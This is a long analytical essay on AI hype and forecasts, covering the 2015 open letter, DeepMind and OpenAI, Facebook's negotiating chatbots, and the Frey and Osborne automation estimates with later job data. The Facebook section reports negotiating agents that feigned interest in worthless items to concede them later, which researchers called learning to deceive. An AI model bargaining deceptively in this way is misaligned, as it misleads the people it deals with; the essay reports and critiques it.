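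In January 2015 some seventy researchers met behind closed doors in Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety. CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge University, reported that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had paid for the meeting. On 11 January the organisers published an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that the systems do what people want, and they thought the end of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". Superintelligence appears only in a longer document attached to the letter. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, among them Hawking, Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, the founders of DeepMind and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Bostrom signed, and so did Oren Etzioni, who a year later ran the poll meant to show that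 experts were not worried. Signing the letter did not commit anyone to expecting superintelligence soon.

The technology site CNET titled its report *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). Its first sentence conceded that a "sociopathic supercomputer" was decades away, but referred to the time "when -- not if" machines become smarter than people. The signatories had not agreed that this would happen. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused the reporters of lying and pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped to write the letter. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to it, told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the press and that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us".

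The rebuttal's writer had said that the institute wanted the question of runaway AI explored without any particular urgency. Then Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and talked of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science had to add a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's concern. Selman was right about what the letter said in 2015, but his doubts about future machines have not held up well. He thought it unclear whether computers would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, and suspected that the barriers might be fundamental. The leading models of 2026 write software and prove new theorems.

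### Companies founded on the expectation

At DeepMind the expectation came before the results. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Demis Hassabis hesitating on stage at a conference by San Francisco Bay before saying that he meant to build "AGI". That was in August 2010, two years before the ImageNet contest that made deep learning famous. After Google bought the company in January 2014, Hassabis compared it to the Apollo programme and said it already employed a hundred researchers with doctorates. IBTimes UK quotes its mission as to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". When a company with that mission announced that a program had mastered Atari games or Go, it implied progress towards the larger goal, whereas a university group with the same program would have reported a very good game player.

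OpenAI followed in December 2015. In a statement reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), its founders promised to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, free from any need to make money, but called the work difficult and the outcome uncertain. The press led with the money. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that technology giants had joined to invest $1 billion, although that sum had only been promised. In 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI published old emails in which he had urged the founders to announce far more than the $100 million they planned to raise, "to avoid sounding hopeless". By OpenAI's account, the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Musk had spoken of AI as summoning the demon little more than a year before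 he helped to found the laboratory, so he supported building the technology he feared as well as restraining it.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook published a paper on bargaining. Within seven weeks, newspapers in several countries were reporting that the company had shut down machines with a secret language.

The experiment itself, which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) describe in *Deal or No Deal?*, was modest. Two parties had to divide between five and seven objects, all of them books, hats or balls. Each party knew what every object was worth to itself, ten points in total, and did not know the other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The researchers paid people online to hold 5,808 such negotiations and trained a neural network to imitate them. The imitator wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they tried two improvements.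 One was practice, in which the program bargained with another program and training made the words that led to good deals more likely. The other was looking ahead. Before each message the program drafted ten candidates, played out the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one that promised the most points. Against people, who were told that their partner was human, the four versions did as follows:

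| Version | Average points, program and person | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With practice | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With looking ahead | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

A failed negotiation counts as zero in the averages. The version with both improvements outscored its human partners, which was an achievement for the time. But it scored no more points than the plain imitator, and came out ahead because its partners did worse. Over 40% of its negotiations ended with nothing for either side. Lewis and colleagues report this, and explain that people often preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn opponent.

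The paper covers the famous secret language in one sentence. When both programs learned during practice, their messages drifted away from human language because they earned points for deals but none for good English. One line from these exchanges was "balls have zero to me to me to me", with "to me" repeated several more times. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared this to saying "the" five times to mean five copies of an object. To prevent the drift, the researchers let only one program learn and returned to the human examples after every four rounds of practice. Programs that invented codes were not new to the field. A group at OpenAI had deliberately set programs to do this and published the results that March.

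In its announcement, Facebook claimed more than the paper did. It described the drift as the agents having "developed their own language for negotiating", the phrase that later caused the panic. It said that the best program matched human negotiators and that this proved the bots could "think intelligently about what to say". It also said that the model negotiates until it succeeds, but in the experiment its partners walked away from it more often than from any other version. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, complained in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) that company laboratories were publishing material that looked like journalism but had little of its scepticism. At the time, Facebook was advertising for an editor to run "campaigns" about its progress in AI.

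The researchers were partly responsible too. They wrote, with emphasis, that their agents had "learnt to deceive". They meant that a program sometimes asked for an object worth nothing to it and later gave it up as if making a sacrifice. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, points out that specialists use words such as "learn" and "predict" without implying any thought, while the public hears them in their everyday sense. He recommends explaining what the word means in each case. "Deceive" needed explaining more than most, because readers will naturally assume it implies intention.

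Journalists spread the story gradually. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* quotes an Atlantic article from 20 June that already described a "non-human language". BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the later steps. On 14 July the design magazine Co.Design printed part of the odd exchange and asked whether anyone should stop AI from inventing languages. The next day Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation, and ten days later he argued publicly with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, over whether such talk was irresponsible. On 29 July the website Inquisitr connected the exchange with Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, an Indian news agency cited Tech Times, and most of the Indian press copied the agency. The agency placed the experiment after Musk and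 Zuckerberg's argument, although the paper had appeared more than a month before it.

By 1 August the Sun was asking whether machines were taking over, and an Australian broadcaster had declared an "artificial intelligence emergency". The claim that Facebook had shut the programs down had some basis in fact. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that the team had stopped some experiments in which the programs were not using English properly, changed the set-up and continued the project. He said nobody had panicked. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) keeps its original headline but now carries a note that fear was not the reason for the shutdown.

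The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) appeared on 2 August, a day after most of the British headlines. Some of the debunking carelessly understated what the programs could do. The Register dismissed them as "dumb bots" and blamed a software bug, but they had worked exactly as their scoring rules implied. They had also learned a real skill, bargaining over books, hats and balls. They could bargain over nothing else, so they gave little support to belief in superintelligence and little reason for fear.

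### What the press usually wrote

Despite such episodes, studies of ordinary coverage suggest that the press did not mostly frighten people. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, a study for the Reuters Institute in Oxford, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) examined 760 articles about AI published by six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% dealt with companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the journalists' cited sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Musk appeared in nearly 12% of the articles.

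Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) covered a much longer period in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They took paragraphs that mention AI from The New York Times between January 1986 and June 2016, and paid online workers to judge how optimistic or pessimistic each one was and what it was about. Discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009. It was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period, though worries about losing control of AI, about ethics and about jobs grew in the last few years of the period. Horvitz had a stake in the subject, since he directed research at Microsoft and had signed the open letter, but the workers who rated the paragraphs did not.

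Neither study shows how much of the coverage was hype, because an accurate report of a new phone counts as industry-led and an optimistic paragraph may be well supported. One American newspaper is also a narrow basis for judging the "public perception" in the title. Still, the figures make it likely that readers saw far more cheerful product news than stories about killer robots. Such news could also build an expectation while attracting less attention, because few people rebutted it.

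### Promises that attract money

Sociologists of technological expectations study the effects of a promise without judging whether it is true. The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described the process in a 1993 thesis. If enough people accept a promise about what a technology will be able to do, fulfilling it becomes a task that somebody has to carry out, and a firm or government that ignores it starts to look negligent. The task attracts money and staff, rivals join so as not to fall behind, and their combined work makes the promised result more likely.

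DeepMind fits this pattern fairly well. Hassabis stated his aim when there was little to support it. The aim attracted investors and then Google, their money paid for a hundred researchers, and the researchers produced the Atari player and AlphaGo. Those results made the aim more believable and brought in more money, both for DeepMind and for its competitors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes the later funding of OpenAI, which included $10 billion from Microsoft in January 2023 and a round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, the largest that any private technology start-up had raised. By then OpenAI had working products with very many users, so investors were no longer paying only for a promise.

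This complicates the charge of hype, since a promise may help to create the evidence that it lacked at first. But money can't make an unworkable approach succeed, and the expert systems of the 1980s had plenty of it. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) recall that in 1996 an expert on software agents, programs that act for a user on a network, warned that companies which failed to invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later the expert conceded that the assumptions had been too high. Agents did become a large business in the 2020s, but they were based on language models that nobody in 1996 had in mind. An account of expectations that covers only DeepMind selects a success in hindsight and leaves out cases like this one.

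### The hype cycle

The best-known description of how such promises rise and fall is the "hype cycle", which the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. In this cycle, a new technology attracts notice and expectations climb to a peak. They collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" when projects fail, then recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, until it settles into ordinary use. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain the hype cycle as the sum of two curves, one for a burst of excitement that fades and one for slow, S-shaped growth in what the technology can do.

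The hype cycle encouraged some people in the late 2010s to expect a third AI winter, but its record is poor. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies. Of more than 200 technologies, over fifty appeared for a single year, and only a handful followed the curve even roughly as expected. In August 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

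The curve is also hard to apply to AI. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen say that neural networks and software agents each went through the cycle several times. If a technology can restart the cycle at any time, almost any history will fit, and the curve can't help us decide where on it we are. They also combined sixteen published drawings of AI's summers and winters into a single temperature chart, stretching each drawing so that its highest point became +10 and its lowest −10. This gives a small boom in one drawing the same temperature as an enormous one in another. The chart therefore shows that people tend to draw the history of AI as waves, not how large the booms were.

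### Arguments about motive

Many critics think the expectation of superintelligence spread because it was useful to the people spreading it. Yarden Katz (2017), in *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, argued that companies and their academic partners had relaunched familiar data analysis under the grander name of AI. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna (2025), in *The AI Con*, treated promises of salvation and warnings of doom as versions of the same sales pitch, since both imply that the product is immensely powerful. James O'Sullivan, in *Noema* magazine in December 2025, also saw talk of superintelligence as a bid for power.

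Belsunces Gonçalves gives the most developed account. Ordinary hype is about a product and is soon tested against the facts. What he calls "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can yet check it and investors can go on believing. This suits venture capital, because a fund that backs many risky firms needs only a few enormous successes and gains from anything that makes one seem possible. He also cites reports that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to define AGI by profits of at least $100 billion, which is not a measure of intelligence. He notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned the US Senate about the dangers of AI while another of his ventures, Worldcoin, was marketing itself as part of the remedy.

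Some of this is persuasive, particularly about companies. The claim that the promises cannot be checked is less persuasive, and Belsunces Gonçalves's own examples count against it. In 2011 Shane Legg gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2024 that it might come as early as 2026, or much later, and Hassabis has named 2030. Vague definitions will leave room for excuses, but these predictions have dates that most readers will live to see.

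The usual reply is that many of those who gave warnings had nothing to sell. Hawking and Wilczek were physicists, and Russell was a professor who had co-written the standard textbook. Good published his argument in 1965, when there was no industry to promote. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which has more than 134,000 signatures, doesn't look like salesmanship either, since it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. But people can have interests other than profit. The Independent article recommended a kind of research that its writers' own circle was doing, and Tegmark had helped found one of the institutes it named. Musk was investing in AI companies when he made his speech at MIT. Still, if every such interest disqualified a speaker, nobody would be left on either side, since sceptics also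 have books and reputations.

A speaker's motive does not settle whether a claim is true, and it matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Readers can examine Good's argument for themselves, and his reasons for writing it have no bearing on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Outsiders have much less to go on when a company describes its own unpublished system, and the company's interest is a good reason to wait for the data. Facebook did publish the data on its chatbots, and anyone who read the paper in June 2017 could have found that the best negotiator failed to reach a deal four times in ten.

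## How the forecasts of mass job loss were calculated

Predictions of mass job loss looked more solid than warnings about superintelligence because they came with a percentage. The best-known figure is 47%, the share of American employment that the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne considered at high risk of automation in their September 2013 working paper, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Both worked at Oxford, as did Nick Bostrom, whom they thank, among others, for suggestions.

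Economists had generally assumed that computers replace people in routine work, which follows rules that a programmer can write down. In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of a task with too many factors for such rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyotas to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that, because of machine learning, computers were no longer limited to routine work. They argued that, with enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task outside a few "engineering bottlenecks". These were perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creativity, and social intelligence. Frey and Osborne thought engineers were unlikely to overcome them fully within a decade or two. Their 47% estimate depends on this large claim about the technology of 2013.

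### From 70 labels to 47%

Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. It describes 903 occupations, with a written list of tasks for each and scores for the skills the work requires. They merged some occupations to match the official employment statistics and dropped those with missing data, which left 702 occupations with 138 million jobs, or 97% of the total.

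Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they then went through the task descriptions and labelled 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1, for automatable, if they thought "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks given enough data, and a 0 if not.

Next they chose nine O\*NET scores to represent the bottlenecks. For manual dexterity, for instance, screwing in a light bulb takes a low level, packing oranges quickly a medium level, and open-heart surgery a high level. The table gives the nine scores and their averages in the occupations the method later rated as low, medium and high risk.

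| Bottleneck | Score | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |
| | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Creativity | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Perception and handling | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
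| | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| | Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |

Surprisingly, high-risk occupations need slightly more dexterity than low-risk ones, so on these averages dexterity offers no protection. It may still matter in combination with other skills, as it does for surgeons. But social and creative skills seem to account for most of the difference between safe and unsafe jobs.

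A program then extended the labels from the 70 occupations to all 702. It was a Gaussian process classifier, which in effect compares each occupation with the labelled ones on the nine scores. The more an occupation resembles those marked 1, the higher the value *f* that the program gives it, and the more it resembles those marked 0, the lower the value. A formula turns this value into a probability:

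P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A value of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a value of 3 gives about 0.95 and a value of −3 gives about 0.05. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a probability near 0.5, which is reasonable because the 70 provide no information about it.

Finally, Frey and Osborne classed every occupation above 0.7 as high risk and every occupation below 0.3 as low risk, and counted the people employed in each class. The high-risk class contained 47% of employment, the medium class 19% and the low class 33%. Most workers in transport, office support and factory production fell into the high-risk class, along with cashiers and telemarketers. Managers, teachers, scientists and most health workers were in the low-risk class.

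Frey and Osborne used supervised learning, a form of machine learning, to forecast the effects of machine learning. They had 70 labelled examples, while the ImageNet network of 2012 had 1.2 million, but a small set can be enough when each example has only nine scores. To test the program, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. Given one occupation marked 1 and one marked 0, the program ranked them correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for a simpler linear model.

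This test shows that the labels followed a pattern, but not that they were right. Anyone can check an image classifier's label against the photograph, but nobody in 2013 could check whether machines were able to do a paralegal's whole job. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that the true answer becomes known only once an occupation has been computerised. The test was also easier than the real task because it used the 70 clearest cases, while most of the 47% comes from occupations that the experts had felt less sure about and a program classified.

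The program's answers sometimes differed from the experts' labels. The experts had labelled waiters as not automatable, for example, but the program rated them as automatable. In *Automation and the future of work*, a reply to their critics, Osborne and Frey (2018) say that the program "was proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. One such chain shows that some diners will do without waiters, but it doesn't show that a machine can do everything a waiter does. The accuracy test also counts any departure from the experts' labels as an error, so Osborne and Frey can't treat both agreement and disagreement with the labels as evidence for the program.

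### Scoring workers instead of occupations

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of the clerks in an American survey did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne rated at 92%, the share was 4%.

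An invented case shows how much depends on this. Suppose that an insurance office employs ten claims clerks. A new program can check forms and write standard letters, but it can't calm an angry customer or train a new colleague. Two of the clerks do nothing but paperwork, so the program could do 100% of their work. The other eight spend 65% of their time on paperwork and the rest with people. On average, then, the program could do 72% of a clerk's work. With a cut-off of 70% for high risk, the two ways of counting give these results:

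| Method | What it compares with the cut-off | Clerks at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| By occupation | The average clerk, at 72% | 10 of 10 |
| By worker | Each clerk, at 100% or 65% | 2 of 10 |

In both rows, the same program could take over the same amount of paperwork, equal to the full-time work of 7.2 clerks. Neither method produces that number. Counting by occupation can also give too low a figure. If the eight clerks spent 60% of their time on paperwork, the average would fall to 68% and nobody would count as at risk, not even the two whose entire work the program could do. The published studies apply the cut-off to an estimated probability rather than a share of working time, but averaging distorts their results in a similar way.

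Arntz and colleagues used the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which people in many countries report what they do at work. The survey data gave only broad occupational groups, so each American respondent matched several of Frey and Osborne's scores. They kept all the matches and fitted a formula that predicted the score from the person's tasks and circumstances. They then gave more weight to the matches that agreed best with the formula, fitted it again, and repeated this until the weights stabilized. They used the final formula to calculate a score for every worker in 21 countries. In the United States, 9% of workers had a score of at least 70%. In the other countries, the figure ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. Other researchers had put the German figure at 59% by applying the American scores directly to German occupations.

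The fall from 47% to 9% may not come entirely from differences in tasks. A formula like this tends to pull extreme values towards the middle, because it predicts what is typical of people with certain characteristics. Arntz and colleagues report that their scores clustered much less at the two ends than Frey and Osborne's. Many jobs could therefore have dropped below 70% for statistical reasons, without anyone finding a task in them that machines can't do. Contact with customers is also weak protection against automation on its own. Cashiers deal with customers all day, and shops have replaced many of them with self-service tills.

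The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that had commissioned the Mannheim paper, then published an estimate by two of its own economists. In *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) tried to stay closer to the original method. They used the Canadian part of the survey, which recorded occupations in more detail (Quintini, 2019). They found the occupations that the Oxford group had labelled, related the labels to the bottleneck skills that individual workers reported using, and applied the result to other countries. They estimated that 14% of jobs across 32 countries had a probability of automation above 70%. The share was about 6% in Norway, 10% in the United States and a third in Slovakia.

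According to the technology site GeekWire, Nedelkoska and Quintini considered their results more realistic because they had 4,656 observations, compared with 70 in 2013. The extra observations capture more of the variety in people's work but add no information about what machines can do, because every worker was given the 2013 label for their occupation. Arntz and colleagues likewise fitted their formula to the Oxford scores. The figures of 9%, 14% and 47% are therefore all based on one group's opinion of 70 occupations, and the differences between them reflect statistics and the organisation of work.

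Much of the gap between 14% and 47% also depends on the choice of cut-off. In the OECD study, another 32% of jobs had a probability of automation between 50% and 70%, so a cut-off of 50% would have given a headline figure of 46%. Osborne and Frey make a similar point, noting that the median job in the study has a 48% probability of automation. They see the extreme scores in their own results as a sign of justified confidence, because their program predicted hidden labels better than the OECD's linear model did. However, that comparison again covers only the occupations with labels.

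They also object, fairly, that the Mannheim formula included sex, education and income, so that a female taxi driver with a doctorate counts as safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. Income may partly stand in for tasks that the survey missed, since a highly paid accountant probably does different work from a badly paid one, but the estimate is then less purely task-based than its name suggests. They also doubt that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain the gap, and complain that the OECD published no breakdown by occupation that would show such variation. Their doubt is plausible for truck drivers and cashiers, but much less so for bookkeepers.

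Their best argument is that firms can rearrange work to suit a machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries later adopted the tractor. Similarly, the manager of the insurance office could give all the paperwork to the program and all the customers and trainees to three clerks. That would eliminate seven jobs, although only two were considered at risk when counting by worker.

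### From "at risk" to "lost"

Frey and Osborne called the jobs in their top class "at risk". Readers could easily misunderstand this, because in everyday English, people whose jobs are at risk may soon be out of work. A score of 95% meant that an occupation very probably belonged with those that machines could take over, but many readers took it to mean a 95% chance of losing the job.

A speech by Andrew Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, shows how the wording shifted. In *Labour's Share*, delivered to the Trades Union Congress on 12 November 2015, he discussed estimates of this kind for Britain and the United States. He multiplied each probability by the number of people employed, according to a quotation on ForexLive, a site for currency traders. He concluded that up to 15 million British jobs and 80 million American ones "could be at risk of automation". He added that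 such projections might be "far too pessimistic", and the Bank's press summary quoted him as saying that technology had historically "enriched labour".

Haldane multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by its probability of automation, while Frey and Osborne counted all the jobs in occupations above a cut-off probability. An occupation with 100,000 workers and a probability of 0.6 therefore adds 60,000 jobs to Haldane's total and none to Frey and Osborne's. This may be one reason his estimate was 80 million American jobs, when 47% of the employment in Frey and Osborne's data is about 65 million.

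In The Independent that evening, Chu (2015) kept the words "at risk" but described robots taking over the jobs. The trade publication Central Banking reported a warning that Britain could see "as many as 15 million people replaced by robots". A month later the finance blogger Chris Skinner (2015) wrote in *We are the Robots* that the Bank forecast half of all jobs could be lost, "equating to 15 million lost jobs". By then Haldane's caveat was gone, and a calculation about technology was being presented as a forecast about employment.

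Skinner also told readers that accountants were "95% likely to be wiped out", and sent them to a BBC web page, "Will a robot take your job?", where they could look up their own occupation. Frey and Osborne had helped the BBC to build it, using their estimates and figures from the Office for National Statistics and the consultancy Deloitte. Oxford's submission to REF, the national assessment of British university research, presents the tool as a way to improve public understanding. A page that answered that question with a percentage was bound to mislead many visitors, and Frey and Osborne share the responsibility for that. They also brought their research to a business audience in *Technology at Work* (Frey and Osborne, 2015), a report for the bank Citi, which later supported their research programme at Oxford.

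By 2018 the stronger wording was standard in the United States. Axios, a news site, wrote that the two said automation "could wipe out 47% of American jobs". The American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* explains the hand labels and the classifier to policymakers, but it too describes the result as a prediction that 47% of jobs "could be lost".

Press reports also overstated the lower estimate. A heading in the OECD's policy brief, OECD (2018), reads "only one in seven jobs may be lost to automation". Robotics and Automation News (2018) reported this as *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs*, and a 2019 summary of a Daily Mail story, posted by the social-security association ISSA, states that 14% "will be fully automated" in 20 years. The reported number of workers grew as well. IZA World of Labor, a site run by labour economists,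 put the 14% at just over 66 million people, whereas a press report quoted on the blog beSpacific gave a figure of 210 million jobs at risk. The larger number evidently includes the 32% of jobs with a probability of automation between 50% and 70%, which the OECD expected to change but not disappear.

Books spread the expectation further, notably Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015). Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) had doubts about superintelligence but accepted the job forecasts. They cited with approval Ford's view that no form of employment is immune to automation. They treated automation as the real danger and called on governments to plan for it.

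Dubhashi and Lappin demanded "a good analysis and estimate of the risk" before anyone acted on warnings about superintelligence, but they applied a much lower standard to the job forecasts. Doubting superintelligence while fearing for jobs is consistent, because a firm can replace people with many narrow systems. But if each system does one task and most jobs combine many, replacing a whole worker takes several systems and someone to coordinate them, which is close to what Arntz and colleagues were saying.

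Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019) quotes Frey as saying that the shift of work to robots had "a big role" in Donald Trump's victories in Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2016. This claim is about machines already in factories, so it could be true even if the 47% estimate was badly wrong.

### The authors' defence

In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction". It estimated how exposed existing jobs were to recent technology, meaning the share of work that machines could in principle perform, and "said nothing about the pace at which jobs will be automated away". They had written in 2013 that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and had listed wages, regulation and public resistance among the factors they left out. They are right that exposure is different from job loss, and most of the press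 was wrong to treat them as the same.

Frey and Osborne are less convincing about the pace. The 2013 paper describes the jobs at risk as ones that could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". It also says that readers can treat the scale of probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the high-risk occupations going first, and that truck driving will soon be automated. These statements about timing are loose, but they gave readers a basis for taking the 47% as a forecast for the 2020s or early 2030s. Frey himself used the word "prediction", telling the New Statesman that the work was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", and the pair's own institute called it a "startling prediction" in 2019.

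### What an exposure figure leaves out

The first factor is cost. If the ten insurance clerks earn $40,000 a year each, a program that does the work of 7.2 of them saves at most $288,000 a year. If the program costs $300,000 a year to run, the office keeps its clerks, even though their exposure is unchanged. A machine that saves money in one country can therefore lose money in another where wages are lower. OECD's *The future of work* cites a 2015 Boston Consulting Group forecast that advanced robots would cut labour costs in China by up to 18% by 2025, but would bring no gain in the near future in India or Indonesia, where labour was cheaper.

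Firms also take time to adopt profitable technologies. Arntz and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which only 18% of German firms knew of "Industrie 4.0", the government's project for connecting factories digitally, and 4% had started on it or were about to. Public resistance can also stop a project. Frey and Osborne cite the British government's £12.7 billion plan for electronic patient records, which it dropped in 2011 after doctors opposed it. Telephones took more than seventy years to spread from 10% to 90% of American households and smartphones took about eight, so forecasters have no standard speed to apply.

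Workers' tasks change in the meantime. Clerks who no longer fill in forms may spend more time with customers, and studies of earlier computerisation found that much of the adjustment happened through such changes within occupations. New occupations also appear, such as social media manager, and a method that scores only the jobs of 2010 cannot count them.

The largest omission is probably demand. Once the program does 72% of the work, each insurance claim needs 28% as much human labour as before. If the number of claims stays the same, the office needs 2.8 clerks instead of ten. But if claims become cheaper to handle, the company may lower its prices and sell more policies. With twice as many claims it needs 5.6 clerks, and with four times as many it needs 11.2. It would need the original ten at about 3.6 times as many claims (1 divided by 0.28). An insurer is unlikely to grow that much,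 but whole industries have. The OECD cites work by the economist James Bessen showing that employment in textiles, steel and car-making grew strongly during periods of rapid technical progress. Arntz and colleagues cite an estimate that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010.

Farm employment fell instead, because people do not eat four times as much when food gets cheaper. Osborne and Frey point out that agriculture employed over 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, and that an estimate like theirs made in 1900 would probably have given a similar figure. They offer this as a reason to take their 47% estimate seriously. It also shows how poorly an exposure figure predicts unemployment, since most of the people who would once have worked on farms found other work, though this took most of a century.

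## What happened to employment after the forecasts

Frey and Osborne thought machines could take over the jobs in their high-risk class within perhaps a decade or two, meaning by some point between 2023 and 2033. Economists have since compared risk scores like theirs with changes in employment. Total employment grew, but high-scoring occupations grew more slowly than the rest. Since late 2022, there has been a separate dispute over whether generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is keeping young people out of office work.

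### Tests of the 2013 scores

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021) covers the most countries. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez used labour force survey data from 21 countries to follow employment in 38 occupations from 2012 to 2019. Every country gained jobs, and countries with a higher estimated risk in 2012 gained more than the others. But employment in high-risk occupations grew by 6%, compared with 18% in low-risk ones. By 2019 there were about 10% fewer high-risk jobs than if they had grown as fast as low-risk jobs.

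As Marrison notes in a summary for the American non-profit SSTI, Georgieff and Milanez used the OECD's own task-based scores, which are based on the same 70 hand-labelled occupations. They found worse prospects for clerical workers, skilled farm workers, and metal and machinery workers. This roughly matches the scores, but someone who knew nothing about machine learning could also have predicted it in 2012, because clerical and factory jobs had been declining relative to professional and care work for decades.

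The sociologist Michael Handel (2022) studied US occupations that writers on automation often cite as examples. His article in the *Monthly Labor Review*, the journal of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, follows those occupations from 1999 and adds official projections to 2029. He found little sign that job losses had sped up. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, looks at 11 of the occupations he considered at risk from AI and reports that employment in many of them rose between 2008 and 2018. Forecasters had been most confident about these jobs, so the result counts against their forecasts. But almost half of that decade came before the ImageNet contest of 2012, and the figures for the 2020s were themselves forecasts.

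ITIF's *Oops* (2022) is the most scornful of the three. ITIF, a Washington think tank that also published *All Automation Is Good Automation*, compared Frey and Osborne's scores with American employment from 2013 to the end of 2021. The economy had added 16 million jobs. Insurance underwriters, at the top of the risk list, had increased by 16.4%, while recreational therapists, at the bottom, had declined by 8.9%. Across all occupations, higher scores were associated with weaker job growth, but the correlation was only 0.26, which means the scores account for about 7% of the variation in growth between occupations. The pandemic, which had little to do with automation, may have caused some of the decline in therapists.

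ITIF presents the 47% as a forecast that those jobs "would likely be eliminated" within twenty years, which is the newspapers' version of the claim. Even that version is difficult to refute after nine years. If the losses came evenly, 21% of jobs would have gone by then, which would have been noticeable. If they followed an S-shaped curve with its midpoint in the twelfth year, the loss by the ninth could be below 10%, and new jobs could have hidden it, since 16 million is about 12% of the jobs in Frey and Osborne's data. The total is therefore evidence against fast, steady automation, but it doesn't rule out a slow start. It is even weaker evidence against Frey and Osborne's more careful statement that machines could do these jobs.

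ITIF also remarked that an AI program could make "cool pictures" but could not build a robot that lays carpet. This was a reasonable comment on the technology of 2022. The debate had changed a great deal since 2013, when Frey and Osborne counted creativity among the things that would protect a job.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had won the ImageNet contest, made the best-known forecast about a single profession. At a conference in Toronto in late 2016, he said that people "should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals are still short of radiologists.

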